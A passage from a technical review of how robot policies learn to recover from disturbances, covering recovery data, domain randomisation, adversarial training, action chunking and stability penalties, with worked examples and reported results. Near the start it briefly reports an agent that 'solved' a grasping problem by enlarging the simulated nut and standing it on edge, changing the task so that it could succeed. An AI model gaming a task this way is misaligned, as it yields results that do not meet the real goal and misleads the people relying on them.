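In a simulated test, the screw moved after the gripper missed it. A policy trained with disturbances succeeded in 75% of 40 layouts, compared with 40% for one trained without them. Without a disturbance, both policies succeeded 82.5% of the time. The data for the policy trained without disturbances also lacked random control delays, so the disturbances may not account for the whole difference. Across seven tasks on a real robot, the best of three policy types averaged 74.6% success, but that experiment did not test the recovery data separately.

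Keeping only successful continuations also removes the states that the simulated expert cannot handle. ARSTAG's grasp planner found no way to pick up a nut lying flat, so the real trials of that task started with the nut upright. In another run, an agent solved the problem by making the simulated nut 50% larger and standing it on its edge. The resulting demonstration was physically consistent, but the nut was no longer the original size.

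### Recordings of poor or aimless motion

Real recordings that are unsuitable for direct imitation can still show how to get back to a familiar state. *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Scalise and colleagues, 2025) draws on failed attempts, a policy's test runs, and "play" data, in which an operator moves objects around without completing the task. Its method, RISE, uses offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recordings to choose actions with high long-term reward. RISE gives every expert step a reward of 1 and every other step a reward of 0.

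Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ. With γ = 0.95, an action that leads back to the expert's states in five steps is worth 77% of being there already, and one that takes 20 steps is worth 36%. The policy therefore learns to take the quickest recorded way back, even if the operator was not trying to return.

This works only if the recordings connect, but two motions in a continuous space almost never pass through exactly the same state. RISE therefore makes the policy vary smoothly and, for each state, also uses actions recorded in states that look similar. On a simulated assembly task with play data, this raised success from 16% to 71%, while plain cloning of the expert data reached 15%. On a real task with a lampshade, cloning succeeded 17.5% of the time and RISE 82.5%. Cloning all the data together succeeded 45% of the time on the lampshade task and close to zero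 on the simulated play-data tasks, so the policy has to select from the extra data instead of copying all of it.

RISE avoids errors from a dynamics model because it uses the recorded effects of recorded actions. The borrowed actions can still be wrong, because two states can look alike and need different actions, especially in precise work. On a threading task, RISE reached only 23%, compared with 17% for cloning. Huang and colleagues say that an engineer has to know which parts of a task need precision. In some cases, the expert and non-expert data did not connect even with smoothing.

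### Choosing which examples to add

Any of these programs can produce far more examples than a policy needs. In *It's Not Just More Demos*, D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026) choose a few according to how the trained policy reacts. Their method, CFNBC (Counterfactual Nuisance Behaviour Cloning), changes the lighting, background or surrounding objects in a demonstration but not the robot or the task. The expert's action therefore stays correct, and any change in the policy's action, which they call action drift, is a sign of weakness. On both simulated tasks, ranking 22 visual conditions by action drift gave nearly the same order as ranking them by failure rate.

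Many of the examples with the most drift can expose the same weakness, so CFNBC selects a set that covers different reactions. In a task where two arms pass a cube between them, the success rate under altered visual conditions was 30% before the repair. Twenty random examples raised it to 56%, the 20 with the most drift to 74%, and 20 chosen by CFNBC to 96%. In a cube-stacking task, 30 examples chosen by CFNBC gave 76%, compared with 60% for random ones. Much larger random sets reached 100% on the first task and 89% on the second, so the main benefit of careful selection is that it requires fewer examples.

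The safeguard is that nothing relevant to the action has changed. D'urso and colleagues had to ensure this by hand, for example when they put a patch of cloth under the cubes. A push violates this requirement because a displaced robot should change its action. Drift could then be either a mistake or a correct recovery, so choosing examples of physical recovery would require another way to know the right action.

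## Training in simulations with random forces and friction

A policy can also produce its own recovery data by practising in a simulator. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. Training then makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. For a walking robot, the reward might be high for staying upright at the requested speed and low for jerky motion. If the simulator shoves the robot often enough, some attempts to recover will earn more reward than others, and training will reinforce the actions responsible, so nobody has to work out which step saves the robot.

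Domain randomisation means changing the simulator's settings at random from run to run. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery*, Poddar, McCrory and colleagues (2026) pushed a simulated humanoid with 50 to 300 newtons for 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. They also varied the static friction coefficient from 0.3 to 1.6, delayed commands by 10 to 40 milliseconds and changed the robot's mass distribution. Runs began with the robot standing, squatting, kneeling, sitting or lying on its back. Once it was upright, a harder push knocked it over, so it practised falling and getting up as well as keeping its balance.

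Simulation allows far more practice than a real robot could survive. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) ran 4,096 simulated humanoids at once and collected about 980 million time steps, equivalent to 91 days of continuous walking at 125 commands per second. They disturbed only half of the robots, because the policy otherwise failed to learn a proper gait. Zhang and colleagues used a similar mixture for imitation, with half of the demonstrations noisy and half clean.

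Imitation learning can also use domain randomisation. For example, Tagliabue and How compared tube sampling with demonstrations that included random disturbances, but an expert had to supply every action in those demonstrations.

### Average and worst-case training

Let ξ stand for everything that the simulator randomises in a run, including pushes, friction, mass, delay and the starting state. Reinforcement learning with domain randomisation looks for the policy π that maximises

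E_ξ [ E[ Σ γᵗ r(t) | π, ξ ] ]

where r(t) is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. The inner average covers chance events within a run, and the outer one covers the different conditions.

A policy can score well on this average while doing badly in rare conditions. In the scalar system, let b be the fraction of each command that the motor delivers:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + b·u(t)

Suppose 99 machines in 100 have a healthy motor (b = 1) and one has a motor at quarter strength (b = 0.25). After a push to x = 1, the sum of squared deviations under the rule u = −kx is 1/(1 − (1.2 − bk)²) if the loop is stable. The best gain k depends on how the sums for the two kinds of machine are combined.

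| Objective | Best gain | Cost with healthy motor | Cost with weak motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average cost | 1.25 | 1.00 | 4.71 |
| Lowest worst-case cost | 1.92 | 2.08 | 2.08 |

Protecting the one weak machine doubles the cost for the other 99.

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained for the worst case by adding a second policy, the adversary, which applies forces to the robot. The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's, so the objective becomes

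max over π, min over ν, of E[ Σ r(t) | π, ν ]

where ν is the adversary's policy. Training alternates between the two, improving one while the other stays fixed. On a pole balanced on a cart, the adversary learned to push the pole in the direction in which the cart was already moving. The cart then had to go even faster to stay under the pole, whereas a push the other way would have let it slow down.

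The 2017 experiments used five simulated machines. Mass and friction stayed fixed during training, but policies trained against an adversary generally performed better than those trained without one when tests changed mass or friction. In tests without disturbances, the best policies trained against an adversary also earned about 7% more reward on a two-legged runner and 8% more on a walker, but there was almost no difference on a hopper and a swimmer. Pinto and colleagues warn that a very strong adversary makes learning unstable and can make the task impossible.

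Adversarial training covers only the attacks available to the adversary. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), an adversary learned to topple a four-legged robot with forces of up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. At first it could push sideways in only one direction. The researchers retrained the controller against these attacks, then let the adversary push both ways. It found the remaining weakness by pushing in the direction that had been unavailable before.

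### The link to H-infinity control

Pinto and colleagues took the idea of an adversary from H-infinity control, which George Zames introduced in 1981. This theory also treats the disturbance as an opponent, but measures its effect relative to its size. The H-infinity norm of a loop is the largest possible value of

√(Σ x(t)²) / √(Σ w(t)²)

over all disturbance sequences w. For the scalar system under the expert's gain of 0.7, the norm is 2, which a long steady gust approaches. Independent random gusts give a ratio of only about 1.15, so training on random gusts alone would make the loop look safer than it is.

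The norm also shows how much the motor can weaken. A motor that delivers a fraction b of the command has the same effect as a healthy motor plus an extra force (b − 1)u. Under the expert, this force is 0.7(1 − b)x. Since the loop amplifies any disturbance at most twofold, the deviation cannot sustain itself through this force as long as

2 × 0.7(1 − b) < 1

This holds for b above about 0.286, which agrees with the lower end of the gain margin given earlier. (At the upper end, the same calculation is overcautious and allows b only up to 1.7 instead of 3.1.)

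An adversary with a fixed maximum force cannot fully imitate a weak motor. Running the motor at quarter strength is equivalent to adding a force of 0.525x, which grows with the deviation x. An adversary limited to a force of 0.01 can reproduce this only for deviations up to 0.019, so training never covers a weak motor far from the path.

### When the correct action depends on something unseen

After a push, the expert's rule multiplies the deviation by 0.5 at every step. If the motor loses half its strength, the factor rises to 1.2 − 0.35 = 0.85, so the deviation still shrinks at every step, but more slowly. At quarter strength, the factor is 1.2 − 0.175 = 1.025, so any deviation grows by 2.5% per step even without another push.

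A higher gain would help because any value between 0.8 and 2.2 stabilises both the healthy and the quarter-strength motor. More recovery examples from a healthy machine would not help. If the motor could fall to a twentieth of its strength, however, the gain would have to exceed 4, which destabilises the healthy machine. No single gain works for this system once the strongest motor is 11 or more times as strong as the weakest.

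A suitable gain depends on b, which the policy cannot determine from the current state alone. Suppose the deviation is 0.1 and the policy commands −0.07. With the motor at full strength, the deviation would fall to 0.05, but it rises to 0.1025 instead. Either the motor is at quarter strength, or it is at full strength and a gust added 0.0525. The command that would bring the deviation to zero is −0.492 in the first case and −0.123 in the second. Sending −0.492 to a machine with a full-strength motor would move the deviation to −0.369, more than three times as far from the path as before.

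Another step can show which of the three cases holds. If the policy commands −0.123, the deviation becomes about 0.092 with the weak motor, zero with a healthy machine after a single gust, and 0.0525 with a healthy machine in steady wind. A policy can therefore distinguish these cases if it remembers its recent states and actions, but not if it sees only the current state.

### Inferring friction and wind from recent motion

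Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), developed for legged robots by Kumar and colleagues (2021), trains this kind of memory in a simulator. *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust, Adaptive Policies using Tube MPC-Guided Data Augmentation* (Zhao, Tagliabue and How, 2023) describes its two phases. In the first, one network compresses the simulator's true settings, such as mass, drag and external force, into a short list of numbers, z. The policy receives z along with the state and uses reinforcement learning to learn to act well under each combination of settings.

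A real robot has no access to the true settings, so the second phase trains another network to estimate z from recent states and actions. The simulator supplies the correct z at each time step. As in DAgger, the policy runs on the network's own estimates during this phase, so the training data include the motion that wrong estimates cause.

Neural-Fly (O'Connell et al., 2022) uses a different method to adapt a drone to wind. Before the flight, a network learns a set of functions of the drone's state that can be combined, with different weights for different winds, to predict the aerodynamic force. During the flight, the controller adjusts only the weights and subtracts the predicted force. It can adapt quickly because there are few weights to change.

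Zhao and colleagues combined RMA with the tube method. Their expert was a tube MPC that was given the simulated settings. In the first phase, the policy was trained on samples from the expert's tube instead of by reinforcement learning. The estimator used the last 400 states and actions, covering 0.8 seconds. Training took about 1.3 hours.

The adaptive policy was tested on a simulated drone that flew a heart-shaped path, half of it through wind that exerted a force of 6 newtons. That is about half the drone's weight and 36% more than the strongest force in training. The average position error was 6.1 centimetres. In the windy half, the adaptive policy's error settled below 10 centimetres, while the error of the earlier tube-trained policy, which had no adaptation, was about 50 centimetres. Adaptation therefore removed most of the steady offset that remained after training on tube samples.

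The 36% figure is apparently based on total force. Training allowed up to 2.6 newtons along each axis, for a total of about 4.5 newtons when all three were at their limits. The test wind acted along a single axis, and its force was more than twice the training limit for that axis.

Over 30 random test conditions on the same path, the error averaged 11 centimetres with adaptation and 28 without. A tube MPC that explicitly estimated the disturbance reached 12.5 centimetres but took about 24 times as long to compute each action. These results come only from simulation.

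This kind of inference requires motion. When the scalar system is at rest, x and u are both zero regardless of the motor's strength, so the policy can infer that the motor is weak only after a disturbance. Its first response may therefore be wrong, and the system must be able to recover from it.

### Pushes and falls on legged robots

The effect of a push depends on its duration and the robot's mass as well as its force. A force F acting for a time Δt changes the speed of a robot of mass m by FΔt/m. For example, a push of 300 newtons for 0.1 seconds adds about 0.86 metres per second to the speed of a 35-kilogram humanoid.

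*RecoverFormer* (Liu, 2026) tested a policy in simulation with pushes of up to 300 newtons. The policy, which receives the last second of observations, had trained with pushes of 50 to 200 newtons. It recovered every time at up to 100 newtons, 85% of the time at 150, 79% at 200 and 68% at both 250 and 300. Its success rate began to fall well within the training range, but it still recovered from most pushes above that range.

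Liu's tests of changed dynamics are harder to interpret. With a push of 150 newtons, the success rate was 93.5% on the unchanged robot, 91.5% on a slippery floor (friction coefficient 0.3), 89% with a 30-millisecond delay and 75.5% with a 25% heavier upper body. With all three changes together, it was 99%, which is implausible if each makes the task harder. The unchanged robot's 93.5% also differs from its 85% in the test above, which used the same force. The results are evidence of some tolerance to changed dynamics, but differences of a few points between them mean little.

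Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026), in *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, tested a simulated 15-kilogram four-legged robot with sudden speed changes of 0.5 to 5 metres per second in six directions. Their policy adjusts where the feet land, how hard they push and how fast the gait runs, and a conventional controller turns these choices into joint torques. They trained the policy with speed changes of up to 1 metre per second at first, and later up to 3.

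The robot stayed up 77% of the time, averaged over all push directions and sizes, compared with 50% for a purely model-based controller. It survived every run with pushes of up to 2 metres per second. Holding the foot placement rule fixed during training lowered the average by almost 11 percentage points, more than holding any other adjustment fixed, and most of that loss came from sideways pushes. A policy that commanded the joints directly reached 54%, but its training had followed a general recipe not designed for these pushes. Banuş and colleagues caution that robustness depends strongly on the disturbances used in training, so 54% is not a limit for policies of that kind.

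For falls, Poddar and colleagues gave the reward more information about balance. Part of it depends on the capture point, the spot on the ground where the robot would have to step to come to a stop:

capture point = p + v / √(g/h)

Here p and v are the horizontal position and velocity of the centre of mass, h is its height and g is gravitational acceleration. If the centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the ground and moving at 0.5 metres per second, the capture point is 15 centimetres ahead of it. The reward is lower when this point is far outside the area under the feet.

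The policy got up in 93.4% of 10,000 simulated trials from varied starting poses, taking about five seconds on average. It absorbed pushes of up to 100 newtons mainly with the ankles and those of up to 200 newtons with the hips. It stepped in response to stronger pushes, and from about 300 newtons it also used its hands. Random falls alone were not enough to teach this. Poddar and colleagues trained another version without the capture-point reward, the balance information used to judge each state during training, and the gradual increase in difficulty. That version never got up. Because they removed all three together, the result doesn't show which one mattered most.

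The robot did worse in a second simulator with stricter contact physics, although it still got up every time when nothing pushed it. Under pushes of 200 newtons, it recovered more than half the time if it started standing or squatting. If it started sitting or lying down, it recovered less than a quarter of the time once pushes exceeded 100 newtons. The real robot got up in all ten attempts, but in three of them its joints began to oscillate afterwards and the operators intervened.

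Real surroundings contain obstacles that open-floor tests leave out. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ROOF*, trained a humanoid to get up from under tables and other objects using only its internal sensors. It succeeded in 95 of 150 real-world attempts across seven scenes, some with furniture absent from training. In *UniReLo* (2026), a single policy gets a humanoid up and walking on gravel, grass and slopes of up to 15 degrees. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control for an Inline Skating Humanoid Robot* (2026) describes a real robot that recovered from continuous pushes and handled uneven floors that were not in its training.

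### Continuing the task after a fall

A robot that falls while carrying a box must stand up, find the box again and finish the task from wherever both have ended up. In *I-BFM*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one humanoid policy to carry, push and kick boxes without giving it a fixed motion to follow.

The method learns two networks, F and B. The product F(s, a, z)·B(s′) estimates how much of its future the robot will spend near state s′ if it takes action a in state s and then follows the behaviour numbered z. To set a task, an engineer writes a reward r and computes

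z = average of B(s)r(s) over stored states

and the policy then carries out behaviour z without further training. The state includes the box and its contact with the hands. After a fall, the policy still chooses actions according to where they lead from the present state, so it has no planned path to rejoin. Recorded human motions do shape its style, because part of the training objective favours movements that resemble them.

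OmniContact, the strongest of three rival controllers, plans a reference motion, tracks it and replans when something goes wrong. Han and colleagues disturbed each simulated run when the box was halfway to its target. In the carrying task, they pushed down on either the box, with 200 newtons for 0.2 seconds, or the robot's pelvis, with 2,000 newtons for 0.3 seconds. In the other tasks, they applied the same forces sideways.

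| Task | Controller | Undisturbed | Box disturbed | Robot disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | I-BFM | 94.3% | 91.0% | 89.3% |
| Carry | OmniContact | 92.7% | 60.0% | 1.3% |
| Push | I-BFM | 75.0% | 46.0% | 74.3% |
| Push | OmniContact | 42.0% | 40.0% | 2.7% |
| Kick | I-BFM | 70.0% | 57.3% | 60.0% |
| Kick | OmniContact | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |

The two controllers carry boxes about equally well until something disturbs them, so the first two rows are the most informative. Han and colleagues attribute the gap to re-planning delays and to new plans that start from states the fallen robot cannot reach. But the 1.3% may mostly reflect an inability to get up, although a controller with a reference motion could also learn this. The results after a dropped box, 91% against 60%, are a fairer measure of flexibility. When the box was disturbed in the pushing task, the 6-point difference was within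 the variation between test runs.

On a real humanoid with a 0.7-kilogram box, the policy retried a failed lift and resumed carrying after a person disturbed the robot and moved the box. These trials were demonstrations in a motion-capture room, and the success rates in the table all come from simulation.

### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

The review *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) warns that a narrow range for each random setting may miss the real conditions, while a very broad one can produce overly cautious or even unstable policies. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, measured both effects on a simulated 19-kilogram two-legged robot that had to walk with a 15-kilogram load or on a slippery floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25.

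Both tests lay outside the narrow training range, which covered loads of up to 3 kilograms and friction from 0.4 to 1.2, but within the wide range, which included loads of up to 20 kilograms and friction as low as 0.05.

| Training method | Success with load | Success on slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow range | 3.3% | 53.7% |
| Wide range | 0% | 0% |
| Wide range with RMA | 70.0% | 94.7% |
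| Simulator matched to measured load and friction | 96.0% | 0% |
| Further training in a learned model of the new condition | 97.3% | 98.7% |

With the narrow range, the loaded robot fell backwards soon after the start. The wide-range policy stayed up but walked on its knees, which Dai and colleagues counted as failure. RMA used the same wide range and mostly walked properly, presumably because it could detect whether the load was there and did not have to be ready for every load at once. Its behavior was still cautious, which raised its power use to about 134 watts with the load, compared with 88 for the policy in the last row.

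A textbook chapter in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the robot's dynamics first and then randomising only around what remains uncertain. This can go wrong, as in the fourth row, where fitting the simulator to recorded motion gave a friction coefficient of 0.89 instead of the true 0.25, and the resulting policy never succeeded on the slippery floor. The load estimate was evidently much better.

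Engineers can also introduce the randomness gradually. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for teaching humanoids to move like people, trains the policy on flat ground for the first half of the first training phase, then adds rough terrain. The policy can learn the style of the motion before it has to adapt that style to difficult ground.

Randomising over a wide range does not help with effects that the simulator leaves out. Cha and colleagues trained three policies with ordinary domain randomisation, then added springs, absent from training, to the simulated joints. The robot had to walk at 0.8 metres per second, but it collapsed under two of the policies and did not move forward under the third. Success with ordinary domain randomisation also fell from 94.1% to 89.5% when the ranges were 10% wider than in training and the friction settings changed.

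One alternative to ordinary randomisation draws a small neural network with random weights for every run and uses its output as an extra torque on the joints. Because the torque depends on the robot's state, it can imitate a weak motor or a springy joint as well as a push. Policies trained this way walked at 0.36 metres per second with the springs, and their success rate fell only from 99.7% to 98.4% in the wider ranges. When a real 100-kilogram humanoid crossed a soft gym mat, every policy trained with random networks got across, while every policy trained with ordinary randomisation fell.

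Dai and colleagues record about 30 minutes of motion on the real robot in the new condition, use it to correct a learned model of the dynamics, and continue training the policy inside that model, so they do not need to list the possible effects. In five real trials per condition, the original narrow-range policy always failed, while the adapted policy succeeded four times with the load and all five times on an oil-coated plastic sheet.

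The recordings have to be varied for this to work. A model trained on data from one competent policy predicted stable walking for another policy that immediately fell over in the full simulator. Drawing the same amount of data from 50 policies instead of one raised the final normalised reward from 0.15 to 0.42, and the full pool of 320 gave 0.90. On the real robot, Dai and colleagues used 20 policies, including partly trained ones. To learn to walk well under the new load or on the oily floor, a robot therefore has to collect data while walking badly there, and Dai and colleagues say their next task is to find safer ways to collect it.

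## Changing the controller instead of the data

Recovery data teaches a policy to correct deviations, but some deviations grow only because of how the policy responds. In the two systems with identical demonstrations, the machine settles by itself unless a learned policy interferes. Changing the controller can prevent some of this growth, and the simplest change is to have the policy react less often.

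### Acting for several steps before looking again

A policy that uses action chunks predicts several actions from one state and executes them before observing the state again. Zhang and colleagues, who also proved the noise-injection theorem, show that this can stop errors from compounding without new data.

In system 1 from the earlier pair, a learner that ignores p and copies the expert's u₁ = −0.6q one step at a time cancels the machine's own correction, so any error in p grows by 40% per step. Because q falls to a fifth at each step in the demonstrations, a chunk predicted from one state sets u₁ to −0.6q, −0.12q, −0.024q and so on. An error in p soon changes q, but the chunk does not respond to that change. The learner therefore no longer cancels the pull of q on p, and the machine corrects itself. A chunk of ℓ steps multiplies the error in p by

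0.8^(ℓ−1) × (0.8 + 0.6ℓ)

| Steps carried out per chunk | Factor per chunk | Factor after 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | about 590 million |
| 5 | 1.56 | about 200 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.006 |

Ten steps is the shortest chunk that makes the error shrink. A policy that predicts 20 actions but carries out only the first behaves the same as the one-step policy, so longer predictions alone do not help.

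The general theorem applies to machines that are incrementally stable without the policy, with the constants C and ρ defined earlier. It requires that the policy's actions change with the state at a rate of at most L. The chunks must also be the actions that some policy would take while keeping an imagined machine stable. The imagined machine does not have to resemble the real one. In the example, the imagined machine for the learner's chunks could be system 2, where p shrinks by a tenth per step if the policy ignores it.

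If the policy carries out more than

log(a polynomial in L and C) / log(1/ρ)

actions per chunk, then

execution error ≤ constant × training error

Both errors are sums of squared differences over a run, and the constant does not depend on the horizon. The required chunk length grows slowly with the polynomial; when ρ = 0.8, doubling the polynomial adds about three steps. Zhang and colleagues expect little benefit from chunks much longer than this minimum.

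One experiment used a simulated robot arm that had to hang up a tool, a task from the robomimic benchmark. With 100 demonstrations, executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly improved the success rate, while the number of actions predicted mattered much less. The expert was a deterministic network that saw the full state, so chunks help even when the demonstrations contain no human pauses or hidden information. With 50 demonstrations, noise injection also helped.

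The arm suits the theorem because the policy commands positions, and a fast conventional controller moves the gripper to them. HalfCheetah has no such controller, and its policy commands the motors directly. Action chunks made its performance much worse, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to HalfCheetah being unstable without feedback.

### Gusts in the middle of a chunk

The theorem leaves out disturbances. Suppose a policy for the scalar system, whose deviation grows by a fifth per step without control, observes the state every ten steps and predicts exactly what the expert would do if there were no disturbances. Disturbances of up to 0.01 per step can then push the system 0.26 from its path, compared with 0.02 if the policy observes the state at every step. If deviations instead shrank by a fifth per step without control, the same disturbances could push the system at most 0.05 from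 its path, however long the chunks were.

Experiments show this drawback too. In *Adaptive Mean Flow for Responsive Closed-Loop Robot Control* (2026), chunked policies did significantly worse than single-step versions when a robot had to align blocks with moving targets. A chunked policy also had the worst average result when correlated random disturbances acted on a simulated arm.

*DREAM-Chunk* (2026) assumes that at each step, a random event has a fixed chance c of making the planned action unsuitable. The chance that a chunk of H steps avoids this is (1 − c)^H. If c is 2%, at least one action in a 25-step chunk becomes unsuitable about 40% of the time. The paper proposes keeping several candidate chunks and choosing among them as the state changes.

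A sensor can sometimes show directly that a chunk is out of date. *CLAP* (2026) describes an arm with a suction cup that normally carries out a chunk of 25 actions (0.83 seconds) between observations. If the cup loses its object, the arm finishes the movement without it. The modified controller stops the chunk after the vacuum sensor has detected no object for four steps in a row (about 0.13 seconds), then predicts a new one from a fresh observation.

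Other methods decide in advance how many of a chunk's actions to carry out. The method in *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) estimates this number from the network's attention weights and carries out fewer actions during contact. In *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026), the robot predicts the outcomes of several candidate chunks and commits only for as long as the predicted outcomes agree. In *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies* (2026), a separate network predicts the number. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) also describes a small, fast policy that corrects the remaining actions.

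Replanning more often is not always better, even with unlimited computing time. *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a stochastic policy may switch between different plans each time it chooses again. According to *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, shortening a chunk has a clear benefit when replanning shrinks an error that would otherwise grow. If the error grows either way, the policy itself has to change. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* points out that forcing successive chunks to agree can produce smoother motion but makes the robot less reactive, because it ties new actions to old ones.

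A policy can also receive new observations while it is still generating a chunk. *ActionCodec2* (2026) compares this with ordinary chunks in simulation. With random payloads and friction, feedback inside the chunk raised task success from 64.7% to 79.0%. It raised grasping success from 87.2% to 94.0% when pushes hit the gripper every second, and from 27.6% to 46.2% when the objects moved. Both versions had been trained with reinforcement learning, so the gains from feedback came on top of that training.

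On a stable machine, then, action chunks can keep the policy's own small errors from growing, even without recovery data. This may not work after a larger push, because the next chunk starts from a state that the demonstrations may not cover.

### Adding a stability condition to training

An unstable machine needs frequent feedback, so its policy has to respond correctly to deviations. Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues (2024), in *Stable-BC*, penalise policies that would let deviations grow. If f(x, u) is the rate at which the robot's state changes, a small deviation δ from a recorded state follows

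dδ/dt ≈ Aδ, where A = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u)(∂π/∂x)

Near that state, deviations die away if all the eigenvalues of A have negative real parts. The training loss for each recorded example is therefore

‖u − π(x)‖² + λ Σ max(0, Re σ)

where the sum runs over the eigenvalues σ of A, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose dx/dt = 0.2x + u and the policy is u = −kx, so A = 0.2 − k. An undisturbed recording at x = 0 fits every k. The penalty rules out values below 0.2, but it does not ensure a good value, because it is already zero at k = 0.2, where a deviation neither grows nor shrinks.

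The method needs no recovery examples, but it needs an accurate model of the robot. The learners in Simchowitz and colleagues' impossibility results had no such model.

When the robot must respond to something whose dynamics are unknown, such as an air-hockey puck, Mehta and colleagues penalise both instability in the robot's own motion and how strongly its actions depend on the puck. If the second penalty were too large, the robot would ignore the puck. Their bound on the robot's deviation also grows exponentially with time, so it is uninformative for long tasks.

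Ten people each recorded about two and a half minutes of air hockey with a real robot arm. With 15, 60 or 120 seconds of data, Stable-BC hit the puck more times in a row than plain cloning. With 20 minutes of combined data, the two methods performed similarly, and Stable-BC had done nearly as well with two minutes. The penalty therefore reduced the amount of data needed but did not raise the best achievable performance. In a simulated drone test with noisy commands, Stable-BC also needed fewer demonstrations than DART, even though DART's demonstrations included recoveries. Zhang and colleagues have since suggested such penalties as one way to meet the stability condition in their chunk theorem.

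### Matching the expert's slope

Another approach is to train the policy to copy the expert's response to deviations, rather than accept any stable response. *TaSIL* (Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trains a policy to match both the expert's action and its derivatives with respect to the state. In the scalar system, an undisturbed recording determines the gain if it includes the expert's slope of −0.7 at x = 0.

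To see why slopes matter, let G be the largest gap between the learner's run and the expert's. If the learner's actions are wrong by at most e₀ on the expert's path, and its slopes by at most e₁, its action error on its own path is at most about e₀ + e₁G. The scalar expert turns an action error of e into a deviation of at most 2e, so

G ≤ 2(e₀ + e₁G), which gives G ≤ 2e₀ / (1 − 2e₁) if e₁ is below 0.5

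Plain cloning makes e₀ small but does not constrain e₁. A policy with a gain of zero has e₁ = 0.7, so this argument does not bound the gap.

The learner has to match fewer derivatives of the expert's actions when the expert is more robust. If the deviation shrinks faster than the action error that causes it, matching the actions is enough. If the two are proportional, the learner must also match first derivatives. If the deviation shrinks only as the square root of the error, the learner must match second derivatives as well. On a simulated system with ten state variables, performance worsened at roughly the predicted thresholds.

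On simulated walking and running tasks, cloning with first derivatives nearly matched or exceeded ordinary DAgger and DART. Adding derivatives to DAgger and DART improved them too.

The derivatives are another form of recovery information. An optimal-control expert can supply them as its feedback gains K, and software can compute them for a neural-network expert. For other experts, an engineer can estimate them from recovery examples that record the expert's actions in slightly displaced states. Pfrommer and colleagues found that such estimates worked about as well as exact derivatives. But their simulated humanoid has 376 state variables and 17 motor commands, so each recorded state has 6,392 first derivatives. A human demonstrator can't supply these, and Zhang and colleagues call the requirement for derivatives exceedingly strong.

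### A faster controller under the policy

A separate controller can handle disturbances by comparing the machine's motion with a model's prediction. In the scalar system, the model predicts a next state of 1.2x + u, so the measured next state minus this prediction is the disturbance w. Subtracting that difference from the next action removes the steady offset that a constant wind would cause.

However, each correction arrives one step late. If gusts alternate between 0.01 and −0.01, the late corrections raise the deviation from about 0.007 to 0.013. Practical designs therefore filter the estimate and correct mainly the slower part of a disturbance.

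*Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) puts such a controller under a policy trained with TaSIL. The policy updates a simulated drone's target position every 0.1 seconds. A linear-quadratic controller steers the drone towards the target, and an adaptive controller estimates and counteracts disturbances every 0.01 seconds. The policy learned to fly a circle from ten undisturbed demonstrations. Disturbances pushed the drone off the circle when it flew without the adaptive controller, but it stayed closer to the circle with the controller on.

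The drone still entered a forbidden area beside the circle. To prevent this, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan also trained the policy on states around the demonstrated path, with actions computed from the expert's derivatives, and penalised it for getting too close to the boundary. The safest version therefore still used computed recovery examples. They chose the size of the region around the path by trial, so the method does not strictly guarantee safety. Also, an adaptive layer can cancel only disturbances that its commands could have produced.

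### Learning only what the controller misses

*Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned policy to compensate for the part of a disturbance that a conventional controller misses. The controller, tested on a six-jointed arm, combines model predictive control with a disturbance estimator that filters out changes faster than about 1.8 cycles per second. The policy adds a torque to cancel those faster changes.

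Its recovery data comes from a simulator with oscillating torques, impacts, varied friction and payloads of up to 3 kilograms. The simulator provides the true disturbance, so the reward can directly measure how well the policy cancels what remains of it. The policy needs no expert demonstrations and does not have to learn the whole task.

On the real arm, with an oscillating disturbance and a 500-gram weight, the added policy reduced the average tracking error from 25.7 to 18.5 millimetres (27.8%) on a circle and by 16.7% on a figure of eight. When a motor shook the arm's base, the path error fell by 38.0%. Training had not included a shaking base, but Kim and colleagues note that the shaking produces joint torques similar to the oscillations used in training.

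They also limit the added torque in case the policy is wrong. If ‖x‖ is the size of the tracking error in joint positions and speeds, the original limit is

(c/γ) × (‖x‖² − r²), or zero when ‖x‖ is below r

where c measures how strongly the MPC reduces the error, γ measures how strongly a disturbance increases it, and r is the error below which the policy stays inactive. This guarantees that even the worst policy cannot keep the error from shrinking towards r, provided that the assumptions about the MPC hold and the remaining disturbance is small enough.

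But this limit allowed only about 0.04 newton-metres at a typical error, while the policy sometimes needed more than 1. Kim and colleagues therefore multiplied the limit by 3.5 and capped it at 3 newton-metres. By their formula, this raises the guaranteed error bound from 0.05 to about 0.79. In simulation, the relaxed limit still contained a policy designed to push in the same direction as the disturbance. It also prevented a training collapse that occurred without any limit.

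### A separate policy for returning to familiar states

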